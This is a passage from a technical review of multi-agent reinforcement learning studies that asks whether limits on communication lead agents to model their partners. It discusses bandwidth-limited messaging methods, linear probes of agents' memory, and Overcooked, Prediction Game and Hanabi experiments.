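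Much the same group then asked how far a team can cut its messages without any loss. *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called IMGS-MAC. The method starts from the information bottleneck, the idea that a good message $M$ contains little about the sender's observation $X$ beyond what is relevant to the receiver's task $Y$, so $I(X;M)$ should be small and $I(M;Y)$ large.

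Many earlier methods trained agents on the reward minus a penalty for communication, $R - \lambda s(M)$, where $s(M)$ is the amount sent. With the wrong $\lambda$, a team trained this way gives up reward to send less, even when it could have sent less without losing reward. In IMGS-MAC, the team's first aim is to earn as much reward as it can, and its second is to send as little as it can without earning less.

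1. The agents learn the task with the gate always open. An extra loss, $\lambda_1 U(s_t, \hat s_t^{\,i})$, measures the distance between the true states of all the agents, $s_t$, and a reconstruction $\hat s_t^{\,i}$ that a decoder makes from agent $i$'s internal state and the messages it received. This pushes messages to be informative.
2. The researchers run the finished team and check how much each kind of message affects the reward. If the effect is below about 0.001, they call the message null and block it from then on. The agents need no further training.
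3. For budgets tighter than this allows, the researchers train the gate a little more, with a penalty on each agent's rate of sending.

They trained each version of each task with 10 random seeds. The lowest budgets that cost no reward were:

| Task | Messages | Lowest budget without loss |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction, easy | Continuous | 61% |
| Traffic Junction, hard | Continuous | 46% |
| Traffic Junction, easy | Discrete | 82% |
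| Traffic Junction, medium | Discrete | 52% |
| Predator-prey, hard | Continuous | 24% |
| Predator-prey, hard | Discrete | 26% |

Below these budgets success tapers off, until it approaches that of a team with no messages.

These minimums depend on the method as well as the task. On the easy junction with discrete messages, IMGS-MAC needed 82% of the messages to avoid any loss, while Enforcers used 28% and lost one point. How much a team can cut depends on how many of its messages were useless to begin with. In IC3Net, an older gated method used as the baseline for IMGS-MAC, between 50% and 96% of messages were null when the gate was held open, depending on the task. A moderate cap on a team like that may remove only messages its members weren't using, which would give them no new reason to infer anything about one another.

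The cars at the junction can't see each other, and under a tight cap a car may hear from another only on every fourth step. It might remember the last report and predict where the other car is now, which would be a partner model. But the cars might instead speak only near the crossing, so that silence means "nobody is close". A receiver can follow that convention without predicting anything. Both strategies would give the same 98% success rate.

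IMGS-MAC does put information about partners into its agents, because the decoder's loss trains them to hold it. That makes it a model by design rather than an emergent one. The decoder could still have been useful here. If its reconstructions had held up under a tight budget, the agents would have had to be filling the gaps somehow. The researchers report only success at each budget, and not the reconstruction error. (The decoder also shapes the agents' weights, so it breaks the rule that a probe must not influence the agent it reads.)

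A follow-up, *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (Karten, Kailas and colleagues, 2023), examined message size. Its agents built messages from short tokens, with a penalty for overlap between them. Ten cars crossed the blind junction, again with 10 seeds. At the strongest penalty that still allowed learning, messages shrank to 64 bits and success was 100%. With no penalty, messages took 148 bits and success was 97.6%. An older kind of message, a single undivided block of 512 bits, gave 82.2%. Success rose as messages got smaller, but the sizes resulted from training rather than an imposed limit, and the penalty had other effects too, so the result doesn't show that a narrow channel helps. The paper describes agents as coming to understand each other's intent but doesn't test this.

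### Channels whose width changes

IMAC, a method from 2020, applied the bottleneck idea directly to the messages. *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies a related encoding to teams that coordinate over a graph. More recent work also drops the assumption that the bandwidth is known in advance.

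Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut messages short in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*. Three simulated robots with narrow fields of view explore a 50-by-50 grid and scan three objects in it. They earn reward for newly scanned cells and lose some for crowding together. Each robot sends 32 numbers per step, but the others may receive only the first few, so the sender has to put the important information first.

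In IMAC's approach, which this work builds on, the sender doesn't fix each number outright. It chooses a mean $\mu_d$ and a spread $\sigma_d$ and then draws the number at random. The training loss includes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{d}\left(\mu_d^2+\sigma_d^2-1-\ln\sigma_d^2\right),$$

which adds up, over agents $i$ and positions $d$ in the message, how far each distribution is from a standard bell curve. A number drawn from the standard curve says nothing about what the sender saw. Every departure from it costs something, so the sender departs only where the information earns its keep. Vindbjerg and colleagues add two things in their method, AH-VIB. The sender generates the numbers in order, each depending on the ones before it, and a second loss penalises any fall in expected team reward when the message gets cut:

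$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hier}} = \mathbb{E}_k\left[\max\left(0,\ \bar Q_{\text{full}} - Q_k\right)\right].$$

Here $Q_k$ is the critic's estimate when only the first $k$ numbers arrive, and $\bar Q_{\text{full}}$ is its estimate for the whole message.

Each method was trained with three seeds and tested with 10%, 25%, 75% and 100% of each message getting through. AH-VIB's mean return was −0.2 at 25% and −0.4 at 100%, which is no real difference. CommNet, an older method that averages the agents' internal states, went from −1.8 at 10% to −0.1 at 100%. MADDPG, a standard method with no special treatment of bandwidth, scored −5.4 at 10%, −13.7 at 75% and −1.1 at 100%. The dip at 75% may well be noise, because more bandwidth shouldn't make a team that much worse, and there were only three seeds and a standard deviation of 29 at that setting.

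AH-VIB's flat curve might mean that its messages are well ordered, or that messages don't matter much in this task. The lowest fixed setting is 10%, so there is no silent team to compare with. Each team also trained on a mixture of widths, averaging about 30%, and the researchers then tested the same networks at every width. The causal claim is about what agents learn under a constraint, so testing it requires separate teams trained at different widths, as in the pursuit study. The robots would also have had trouble storing a model of a partner, because their policies take in only the current observation, including a patch of the robot's own map, and the latest messages.

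*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CLOVER, a method for agents that share a radio channel. Three predators hunted on a 10-by-10 grid, and each learned when to transmit. They came to transmit about 65% of the time and ended up doing about as well as a team that always transmitted. On a narrower channel, CLOVER transmitted less often and learned only slightly more slowly, while a comparison method that kept transmitting got worse.

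CLOVER's predators communicate most in the first steps of an episode, according to the paper because this helps them infer where the others start. If so, each predator might keep its partners' positions in memory after communication drops. That memory is a plausible place to look for a partner model, but the rewards and transmission rates don't show whether there is one.

### How senders share out a finite channel

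A sender with limited bandwidth has to choose what to communicate. *When to Communicate* (2026) attributes the value of messages to differences between agents' beliefs, which suggests that a good sender should use its bandwidth for what the receiver doesn't know. However, in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) found senders that communicated what was easiest to see.

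In his experiments, senders look at images or videos and describe them in a few symbols, each with five possible values. A receiver gets descriptions of two scenes and picks, for each of several properties, the scene that has more of it. The senders learn only from the receiver's errors. This is supervised learning, and the agents don't move or act on the world.

In one experiment the images varied in six properties, such as brightness and edge density. Kaszyński measured how much information the messages carried about each property and how well a network could judge that property without the channel. Across the six properties, the two measures had a correlation of 0.964. When he gave the harder properties more weight in the loss, the correlation was still 0.953. Six data points are few, and he calls such correlations suggestive. In a physics task with three properties, the easiest one dominated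 every position in the message.

He also varied the length of the messages. With four symbols, the receiver got all six comparisons right 38.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. With six or eight symbols, the figure was 40.5%.

The receiver sees only the messages, so it lacks all six properties equally, and the experiment doesn't test whether senders track what a receiver knows. It does show that when the channel is finite, the properties of the sender's own input can produce an orderly pattern in what it sends and what it omits. Orderly omission is weak evidence of a partner model for the same reason as in the pursuit game.

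Kaszyński also argues that the number of senders, rather than bandwidth, leads to messages with a separate symbol for each property. Such messages emerged in all 80 runs with four senders, against 35% of runs in a control meant to match their bandwidth. As he describes the control, though, its single sender has $5^4 = 625$ possible messages, while four senders with two symbols each have $5^8 = 390{,}625$ between them, so bandwidth may still be part of the explanation.

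### A channel switch and a probe

To test the causal claim directly, researchers would have to vary the channel and also probe the agents for information about their partners. None of the studies in this section does both, though other studies may. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest.

Two agents move on a 5-by-5 grid that holds two items with different scores. Each agent sees only the cells around it and learns the score of only one item. They succeed if both pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time. At each step, an agent can send one of four symbols (two bits). Each agent has a recurrent memory, and the agents share no weights and learn from reward alone.

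The researchers trained agents under three conditions, in groups of three whose members took turns as partners. They then tested the agents on rounds in which both items had high scores, so that an agent couldn't guess the answer from its own item.

| Messages | Partner visible | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 85% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
| No | No | 40% |

Closing the channel while the partner stayed invisible lowered performance by 45 percentage points. Making the partner visible restored 20 of those points, so agents without messages did learn to benefit from watching each other.

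The probes in this study were simple classifiers that could recover the items' scores and positions from the sequence of symbols an agent sent, with better than chance accuracy. This shows what the agents communicated, but not what the listener held in memory or whether a listener without messages had inferred its partner's score from the way the partner moved.

The codes were partly private to the agents that trained together. Two agents that trained only with each other succeeded together 98.7% of the time, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded only 6.5% of the time, because it had never learned to understand its own symbols. Agents trained in groups of three succeeded with a copy of themselves 94.4% of the time. An agent can thus send exactly what its partner needs without representing anything about that partner, because the two learned their codes together.

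The game would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could keep the partner visible and train separate groups of agents with zero, two, four or many symbols. They could then probe each agent's memory for the score that only its partner has seen, before any message about it arrives. If limits on communication cause agents to model one another, the probe should be more accurate for groups with fewer symbols. The existing study has no condition with both messages and a visible partner, so it doesn't show whether agents that can exchange messages also watch their partners.

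### What a reward curve can rule out

Compression alone can explain most of the flat curves above. The pursuit team needed only 8 bits to encode a position on a circle, and the junction teams had more messages available than they needed. Good performance on a narrow channel therefore doesn't prove that the agents model one another.

A reward curve can still be informative if compared with the best score that messages alone allow. Suppose A has $n$ equally likely goals and can send one of $m$ different messages, and B has no other evidence. B's guess depends only on the message, so B can make at most $m$ different guesses and is right at most $m/n$ of the time. In the earlier example with three goals, B can therefore be right at most 67% of the time with two different messages, but up to 100% if it also sees which way A leans.

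If a team with two messages succeeds 90% of the time, B must be getting information about A from somewhere besides the messages. If it succeeds 60% of the time, we can't tell from the score whether B uses the glimpse. With three messages, we couldn't tell from any score, because B can succeed every time using the messages alone. The most informative channel widths are therefore those too narrow for the messages to carry everything B needs, and a sweep that stops at the lowest budget without loss never reaches them.

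Even a score above the ceiling has several possible explanations. B may infer A's goal from how A moves, A may have learned to exaggerate its lean for B's benefit, or B may respond directly to the lean without keeping any record of A. Telling these explanations apart requires probing and intervening on the agents' internal states. None of the studies above calculates such a ceiling for its task.

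## Experiments that search trained agents for information about their partners

Some experiments have found information about partners inside agents that learned from reward alone. But none of them compared agents whose partners could describe themselves with agents whose partners could not, so they can't show that a lack of messages causes agents to model their partners.

### How to train a probe and what to compare it with

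Suppose researchers want to know whether agent B in the corridor game has worked out A's goal. They play a few thousand rounds with the finished agents. At a chosen step of each round, they save B's internal state, a list of numbers $h$, and label it with the goal that A drew. They then fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that A's goal was "left" as

$$p = \operatorname{sigmoid}(w^\top h + b).$$

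The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting changes only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, while B's network stays frozen. The researchers then count how often the probe is right on rounds they did not use for fitting.

They keep the probe simple because a large network could work out A's goal from raw clues in B's memory even if B had never done so. A linear probe is less able to learn the task itself, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains. That study, which probes language models, also puts all the states from one chain of reasoning in the same set, either training or test. Experiments on agents need the same precaution, because B's memory at step 8 of a round is nearly a copy of its memory at step 7.

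A probe score means little until we know what else could have produced it. Several comparisons help.

- Raw observations. If A is already standing in the left corridor, anyone can read its goal from B's camera. Researchers should train the same probe on everything B has observed so far and see whether B's memory does better.
- An untrained network. Random weights scramble observations without destroying them, so a linear probe can often recover a variable from a network that has learned nothing.
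- Held-out partners. If the same partners appear in the probe's training and test data, the probe can learn to recognise each one and recite its label.
- Separate parameters. If A and B run on copies of one network, what looks like B's knowledge of A may be B's knowledge of itself.

*CoLA* (2026) shows how much an untrained control can matter. One robot arm's controller sends another a learned message of 64 numbers. In a task with a coloured marker, a probe on the messages identified the colour in 73.3% of episodes, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The probe did no better than guessing on messages from a model trained with the channel cut. In a second task, a probe recovered the position in which the first arm presented a box about as well from an untrained control as from the trained system, because the arm's joint readings indicate the position so clearly that even a random projection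 preserves it.

Information about hidden variables is harder to find in trained agents. In *SkyNet* (2026), a study of a card game, only a network trained with added prediction losses contained some linearly decodable information about both players' hidden cards.

### Cooks with partners of different speeds

Overcooked-AI is a simulated kitchen in which two cooks carry ingredients to a pot, cook soup and serve it. Mon-Williams and colleagues used it to test whether an agent would learn to represent how fast its partner was at each part of the work. They trained one agent, called the ego agent, in five kitchens no larger than five tiles by five. The ego agent had a recurrent memory of 128 numbers and earned reward for soups served. For the first 5 million of its 15 million training steps, it also earned a shrinking bonus for putting onions in the pot and cooking the soup. It had no other objective,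 so any model of its partner would be a by-product of learning to earn these rewards.

The partner combined two ready-made networks, one for preparing ingredients and one for serving, and neither changed while the ego agent learned. Partners differed in how many steps they had to wait between actions, with one wait for preparing and another for serving. A partner with waits of 1 and 9, for example, prepared ingredients quickly and served slowly. Both waits came from the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in evaluation. The ego agent always waited two steps.

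The ego agent wasn't told the partner's waits, but it could watch the partner work. Unusually, it could also decide at any step which subtask the partner worked on. This gave it a reason to learn the partner's strengths, since a team makes less soup if it assigns serving to a partner who serves slowly.

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others. A memoryless agent chose its actions using only the current observation. A single-partner agent had the same memory as the original agent but met just one partner in training. A no-influence agent trained with the full range of partners but couldn't assign subtasks.

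The full agent served more soup than the memoryless and single-partner agents, and it assigned work more sensibly. Partners that were relatively faster at preparing ingredients spent more of their time doing so. An agent that only reacted to the state of the kitchen would tend to produce the opposite pattern. If it sent its partner wherever work had piled up, slow preparers would spend the longest preparing.

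The researchers recorded the memories of the three agents with recurrent networks as each played 20 episodes with each of 46 partners in every kitchen. They averaged an agent's memory from the start of an episode up to step $t$, then trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at one subtask from that average, using a score that reflected how far off wrong answers were. The probes did no better than their baseline at the start of an episode, but they improved for all three agents as it went on. They did best on the full agent and worst on the no-influence agent, even though the third agent had trained with only one partner.

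This is good evidence that reward alone can produce memory that carries information about a partner's ability. It also suggests that agents store more of this information when they can act on it. The researchers report, without giving data, that when they made the ego agent faster, it settled on a policy that didn't depend on the partner's properties, presumably because it needed the partner less.

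### A partner that changes halfway

In a second experiment, the partner could change during an episode. In half of the training episodes, a partner with different speeds took over at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the tests, the partner always changed at step 300 of 600, from one that prepared quickly and served slowly to one that did the opposite.

In all three kitchens tested, soup production recovered after the partner changed. The ego agent had kept the first partner mostly on ingredients, and it moved the second mostly to serving. Its average memory also shifted towards the states that the researchers had recorded with constant partners of the second kind. So the agent doesn't just form an impression of its partner early in the episode and keep it.

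The agent could still behave this way with a very small partner model. It could leave its partner on one subtask while the work got done, and switch it to the other when the work slowed down. This rule requires some memory of how well the partner has been doing, but not separate estimates of its speed on each subtask. The probes suggest that the agent stores more information than the rule requires, but they don't show that it uses the additional information.

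### How much the probes establish

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared their probes with a weak baseline, a probe trained on random vectors with the true speed labels. This baseline measures how well a probe can do by learning which speeds are common, but not how much information it could have got from the observations alone or from an untrained network.

The single-partner agent provides a partial control. Telling partners apart could not have increased its reward during training, but the probes still found information about partner speed in its memory. A fast partner changes the kitchen, for example by filling a pot sooner, and a recurrent network will record some of these changes whatever it was trained to do. Training with varied partners can therefore account only for how much better the probes do on the full agent than on the single-partner agent.

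The comparison with the no-influence agent has a different problem, because the two agents saw different evidence. The no-influence agent's partner switched subtasks halfway through so that the agent could observe both, but until then the agent had no direct evidence of its partner's speed on the second subtask. The full agent could try its partner on either subtask at any time. Some of the no-influence agent's low score may therefore come from missing evidence rather than from having no use for it. A fairer comparison would give a no-influence agent's partner the same schedule of assignments that a full agent had chosen, so that both agents would see similar work but only the full agent would have control over it.

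The researchers also trained and tested the probe on the same partners, using 16 episodes per partner for training and four for testing. Some of these partners may not have been new to the ego agent either. The evaluation waits allow only 25 combinations, so at least 21 of the 46 partners must have had other waits, possibly ones from the agent's training. Waits of 2 and 3 appear in both the training and evaluation lists, so up to four of the 25 combinations could also have come up in training. Finally, the researchers trained five agents per kitchen and kept the best performer, so it is unclear how often partner information appears in agents that did less well.

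Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested probes on unfamiliar partners. They trained an Overcooked agent with varied partners and an added loss for predicting the next state, then trained probes on it to classify its partners as early, middle or late in training. When the agent played with people, the players whom the same probes classed as late-stage reported the most Overcooked experience on average. The classes matched reported experience only loosely, but the probes had not been trained on those players.

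Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't test whether changing the ego agent's memory would change how it assigned work. As future work, they suggest starting an episode with the memory from an earlier one to see whether the agent adapts faster to the same partner. Starting with the memory of a *different* partner would be more revealing. If the agent assigned work to suit the old partner until new evidence corrected it, that would show that its decisions depended on its memory.

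### The blind cooks

In a third experiment, the ego agent could observe only its own position, its orientation and what it was holding. Its partners all prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. After training with a range of partners, the blind agent met six new ones in the tests. Three acted at random on at most 10% of steps, and the other three on at least 90%. Over five kitchens and ten random seeds, the average scores were:

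| Agent | Soups per episode |
|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| Recurrent, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| Memoryless | 1.08 |

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners. But they report only scores and videos for these agents, with no probes, and the scores have simpler explanations.

A memoryless agent that sees only its own tile can't remember where it was going or what it did last. It would do badly even if its partner never varied, so its 1.08 soups are weak evidence about partner modeling. The agent trained with one partner might have learned a routine that depended on that partner's habits. Training with many partners could instead produce a single routine, such as going to the pot, trying to fill a bowl and fetching an onion if the bowl stays empty. An agent following that routine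 would do reasonably well with any partner without representing any of them.

An average also doesn't show whether the agent acted differently with different partners. An agent that always behaved the same way could score about 9.4 by making 15 soups with good partners and four with bad ones. Mon-Williams and colleagues expected the agent to do more of the work when its partner was poor. They could test that directly by counting how many onions it carried with each partner. A probe would especially need the untrained control here, because the agent's observations are so sparse that the variety of routes it walks might be enough to identify the partner.

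### Sight, messages and commands

Blindness is also the wrong restriction for testing whether limits on communication cause agents to model one another, because it limits what an agent can observe, not what its partner can send. The partner couldn't report its speed in any of the three experiments, so the study can't show what such a report would have changed.

However, the ego agent could in effect send its partner a one-bit command by choosing between two subtasks. When the researchers removed the command, the ego agent's memory held less information about the partner, whereas under the causal claim a tighter limit on communication should have led to more. But the command carries no information *to* the ego agent, so removing it gave the agent nothing new to infer and only took away a use for what it could already see. Similarly, a sender in the theoretical problems benefits from tracking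 the receiver only because it can choose what to send.

Researchers could test the claim directly in the same kitchens by training some ego agents with partners that announce their waits at the start of each episode, and others with partners that don't. They could then swap the partner at step 300 without an announcement. An agent that had relied on being told might keep assigning work to suit the first partner, while one that had learned to watch should adjust. Probing the agent's memory before and after the swap would show whether it had registered the new speeds. Announced information is easy to decode, but this test avoids that problem because nobody announces the second partner.

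### An intended corridor, decoded but not controlled

An unreviewed blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes a small experiment that closely resembles the corridor game. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and head for goals at the ends of three corridors. Each agent knows its own goal but must watch the other to learn the other's goal, and both lose points if they collide in a bottleneck. The agents learn from reward, and their recurrent memory keeps the layout of the grid.

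Logistic regression probes trained on one agent's memory predicted the other's target corridor much better after a few steps. Their macro F1 score, which balances missed and false identifications and averages the result over the three corridors, rose from 0.344 at the start, about what guessing would give, to 0.903 by step five.

The rise suggests that information about the partner accumulates as the agent watches, but the post doesn't report a probe of the raw observations. On a grid seven squares high, the partner may already be in its corridor after five steps, in which case the probe may only be detecting its position. The steps before the partner enters a corridor would be the most informative, because an observer then has to infer its direction from a slight drift to one side.

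A linear probe's weight vector picks out a direction in a network's activity, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used such directions to steer networks as well as to read them. The author next added the vector for a chosen corridor to the agent's memory in the middle of an episode. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next actions but didn't change its longer-term behaviour. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a stronger immediate effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35.

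According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that the policy reads the partner's intent from different directions in the memory than the probe does. The game's layout may be another explanation. Each agent has its own goal at the end of its own corridor, so learning that the partner is heading right gives an agent no reason to change course unless the two are about to meet. Even a perfect intervention might therefore have had little effect in most episodes.

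The two agents also shared all their weights, and the author warns that this could account for the decodable intent. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) even suggest that parameter sharing can be seen as a form of communication. Shared weights can't reveal which goal the partner drew in a particular episode, because they don't change during play. But they make the two agents behave alike, so one may be able to interpret the other's movements using features it learned for its own. Testing whether this skill extends to partners that behave differently would require training agents separately and pairing them afterwards.

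The author ran into other problems with harder tasks. When two agents learned levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle designed for one player, one solved the puzzle alone while the other stood in a corner. Such extreme specialisation leaves neither agent with much to infer. In Overcooked, adding a vector associated with dishes to an agent's memory lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author couldn't tell what the agent had been led to believe. The drop could have come from damage to the memory as easily as from a changed belief.

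### What another agent can see

An older study, *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020), did compare its probes with the raw input. Its task was based on an experiment in which low-ranking chimpanzees got more food when a dominant animal couldn't see some of it. The learner gained 1,000 points for eating food outside a dominant agent's field of view and lost 1,000 for eating food inside it. The dominant agent didn't learn.

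The best learner saw and moved relative to its own body. It took the food in 93.4% of safe cases and left it alone in 99.3% of unsafe ones. Labash and colleagues then trained a linear decoder on each layer of the network, including the input, to predict whether the dominant agent could see the food. The decoders predicted this reliably for three of the four designs. Their accuracy rose through the network and peaked around the last convolutional layer and the recurrent memory. The network had therefore made explicit what was only implicit in its input, which the blog post's F1 score alone can't establish.

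However, what the dominant agent saw was a matter of geometry, which the learner could work out from that agent's position and orientation and the location of the food, all of which it could observe. The learner's reward also depended directly on what the dominant agent saw. Labash and colleagues call this "level 0" perspective taking, because the agents needed extensive training on the very task that tested them, whereas children and chimpanzees pass such tests without it. The study is a useful precedent for the method, but the two agents weren't a team and had no communication channel to restrict.

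### Removing the units that track a partner

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had more success with intervention in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. They studied pairs of mice that had to poke their noses into ports at nearly the same time to get water, and trained pairs of recurrent agents on a similar task in a grid world. The agents earned points if they reached their ports within two steps of each other and lost points if only one got there in time. The ports moved between trials, so the agents couldn't rely on fixed timing. The agents learned to wait for a partner that was far from its port.

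The researchers measured how much of the activity in each agent's network reflected the partner, leaving out anything that the agent's own position could explain equally well. The share was higher when the agents had to cooperate than when they didn't. Some units, which the researchers called "proceed" units, became active when both agents were close to their ports. "Hold" units became active when the agent was close but its partner was still far away.

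Removing proceed units cut the number of pokes by 73%. Removing hold units barely changed the number of pokes, but more of them were mistimed, as we'd expect if the agent had lost its reason to wait. Removing random units had little effect, even when the researchers removed enough of them to account for the same amount of variation in activity, so general damage can't explain such specific effects.

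Jiang and colleagues' experiment gives much stronger evidence than the blog post that the agents used what they represented, but it concerns a partner's location, which the agents could see. A hold unit may only be comparing two visible distances. To count as a partner model in the sense used here, the units would have to track something hidden, such as where a partner was heading after it had gone out of sight. The experiment also only removed units. A stricter test would change what they represented, by making the hold units respond to a nearby partner as if it were far away, and check whether the agent still waited.

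### Being told who the partner is

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) compared agents that had to infer their co-player's identity with agents that were told it. The agents were self-interested, each with its own reward, so the study falls outside the cooperative setting. They played 100-round games of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents do well if both cooperate but each can gain in any round by defecting.

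An agent played half of its training games against another learner and half against a fixed opponent. The fixed opponent was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nothing identified the opponent, so the agent had to work out the opponent's strategy from its moves.

In a separate test, an agent trained only against fixed opponents found the best response to specific strategies within a single game. The best response differs between opponents, so one fixed pattern of play couldn't have produced these results. This is evidence that the agent inferred something about each opponent from its behaviour. Weis and colleagues report no probes of the network, so we don't know what form this information takes inside it.

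Learners came to cooperate with each other when the pool of opponents was mixed. The researchers trace this to the way adapting to an opponent leaves an agent open to extortion, because the opponent can lead it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two adapting agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

The researchers then removed the need for inference by giving the agent, at the start of each game, either the fixed opponent's five probabilities or a flag marking the opponent as another learner. Across ten random seeds, these agents ended up defecting. So did agents that trained only against another learner.

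Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to varying what an agent is told about its partner. Agents that had to infer their opponent's strategy learned to behave differently from agents that received it, as we would expect if the causal claim were true. But the information came from the researchers rather than the opponent, and the researchers measured how often the agents cooperated rather than what they represented. An agent given the five probabilities from the start may ignore its opponent's moves, or it may still track them but use the result less. Probing both groups for the opponent's strategy partway through a game wouldn't settle this on its own, because one group already has the strategy in its input. The researchers could instead give some agents a false description at the start of a game and count how many rounds of contrary evidence they need to abandon it.

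## Experiments in which agents coordinate by fixed convention

The best evidence so far that agents infer something hidden about a partner came from agents that trained with a range of partners. Agents that train only with each other can instead become so predictable to one another that they have nothing left to infer. This possibility is the strongest rival to the causal claim, because it explains how a team can do well with a narrow channel, or none, without partner models.

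*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention, a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one solution. The rule "A left, B right" fits this definition because "A right, B left" would work equally well, and once the agents have settled on one rule, neither gains by abandoning it alone.

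### A game that pays agents to predict one another

Tessera and colleagues designed a game, the Prediction Game, in which modeling others looks unavoidable. Four agents play, and each has two neighbours. At every step:

1. Each agent sees what its two neighbours did at the previous step.
2. It chooses one of four actions, and also predicts which action each of the other three agents is choosing at that moment.
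3. All the agents receive the same reward, which measures how accurate the predictions were.

The agents can't send messages, and each has its own network and learns separately. The researchers compared agents with recurrent memory to memoryless agents, and also trained a blind version of each. A blind agent receives no observations, not even of its own past actions. A blind memoryless agent therefore has the same input at every step and can only choose its actions with the same probabilities each time.

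After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed policies and tested the team again without further training.

| Team | Recurrent | Memoryless | Blind recurrent | Blind memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two replaced by fixed policies | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind memoryless team could score 9.23 only if each agent nearly always played the same action and the others nearly always predicted it, which did not require the agents to watch one another. Being able to see added about one point for recurrent agents and less than half a point for memoryless ones.

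Tessera and colleagues also measured the mutual information between the agents' observations and actions, and between their memory and actions. Both were low compared with the maximum of 8 bits (two bits for each of four choices: one action and three predictions). They conclude that the agents had learned to ignore their observations.

The low mutual information is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose an agent follows the rule "predict that my neighbour will repeat its last action". If the neighbour always plays action 2, the agent always sees 2 and predicts 2. Nothing varies, so the mutual information is zero, even though the rule depends entirely on the observation.

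Replacing the partners settles the matter better. Each fixed partner repeats an action for $k$ steps and then moves on to the next. Against a visible partner with $k = 3$, the repeat-last-action rule would be right on two steps out of three, compared with one in four for guessing. But the recurrent agents did hardly better than their blind counterparts, and the confidence intervals overlap, so they can't have learned much of this kind. A score of about half is what we'd expect if the two remaining learners still predicted each other and guessed at the fixed partners, since $(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14)/3 = \tfrac12$. (This assumes that the reward counts each of the learners' predictions separately.)

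However, no agent in the Prediction Game has a private goal, so always playing the same action doesn't lower the team's score. In the corridor game, by contrast, the convention "A left, B right" earns the team half a point less per round than full communication. The Prediction Game therefore shows that agents trained together can avoid modeling one another when doing so doesn't lower their score, but not that they will when it lowers their score substantially.

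### Partners that start at a random point

Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch with the two fixed partners already in place. With four actions numbered from 0 to 3, partner $i$ plays

$$a^i(t) = \left(i + \lfloor t/k_i \rfloor + \phi_i\right) \bmod 4$$

at step $t$. The starting offset $\phi_i$ is random in every episode, with $k_i$ possible values. Partner 0 with $k = 3$ and $\phi = 1$, for example, plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The learners can't agree on anything with such a partner, and they can't know its offset in advance.

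This time the recurrent agents learned to predict their partners well, while memoryless agents did worse and blind agents failed. Mutual information rose for both observations and memory. The networks were of the same kind as before, so the earlier agents had also been capable of tracking a partner.

The recurrent agents seem to have had a small partner model. The offset is hidden at the start of the episode, and they needed it to choose their predictions. When $k = 2$ there are only two possible offsets, so a single observed action reveals which one applies. After that the agent must keep count of the steps. The partner never reacts to the learner, so the offset and the step count are enough to predict it. Tessera and colleagues didn't probe the memory for the offset or intervene on it.

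Neither experiment had a communication channel, but only one produced agents that tracked their partners. Lack of communication is therefore not enough to make agents model one another. The partner must also behave in ways that training can't determine in advance.

### Hanabi and its scarce hints

Hanabi is a more natural test, because it limits messages and gives players private information. It is a cooperative card game for two to five people. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack for each colour in ascending order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

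- Give a hint, by pointing out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. This uses up one of eight shared tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses one of three lives.

The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. If it loses all its lives, it scores zero under the official rules.

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. They calculated that players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to fully identify all 25 cards the team needs to play. People get more information from a hint by considering why a teammate gave it. If a teammate points out a single red card, its owner may conclude that it can be played, since the teammate would have had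 little reason to mention it otherwise.

Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse, which gets two cards played with one hint. In one of Bard and colleagues' examples, the first player tells the third player about a 2. The third player will take this to mean that the card is playable, but the second player can see that it is a red 2 and that nobody has played the red 1. The hint makes sense only if the second player is holding the red 1, probably as the newest card, and should play it right away.

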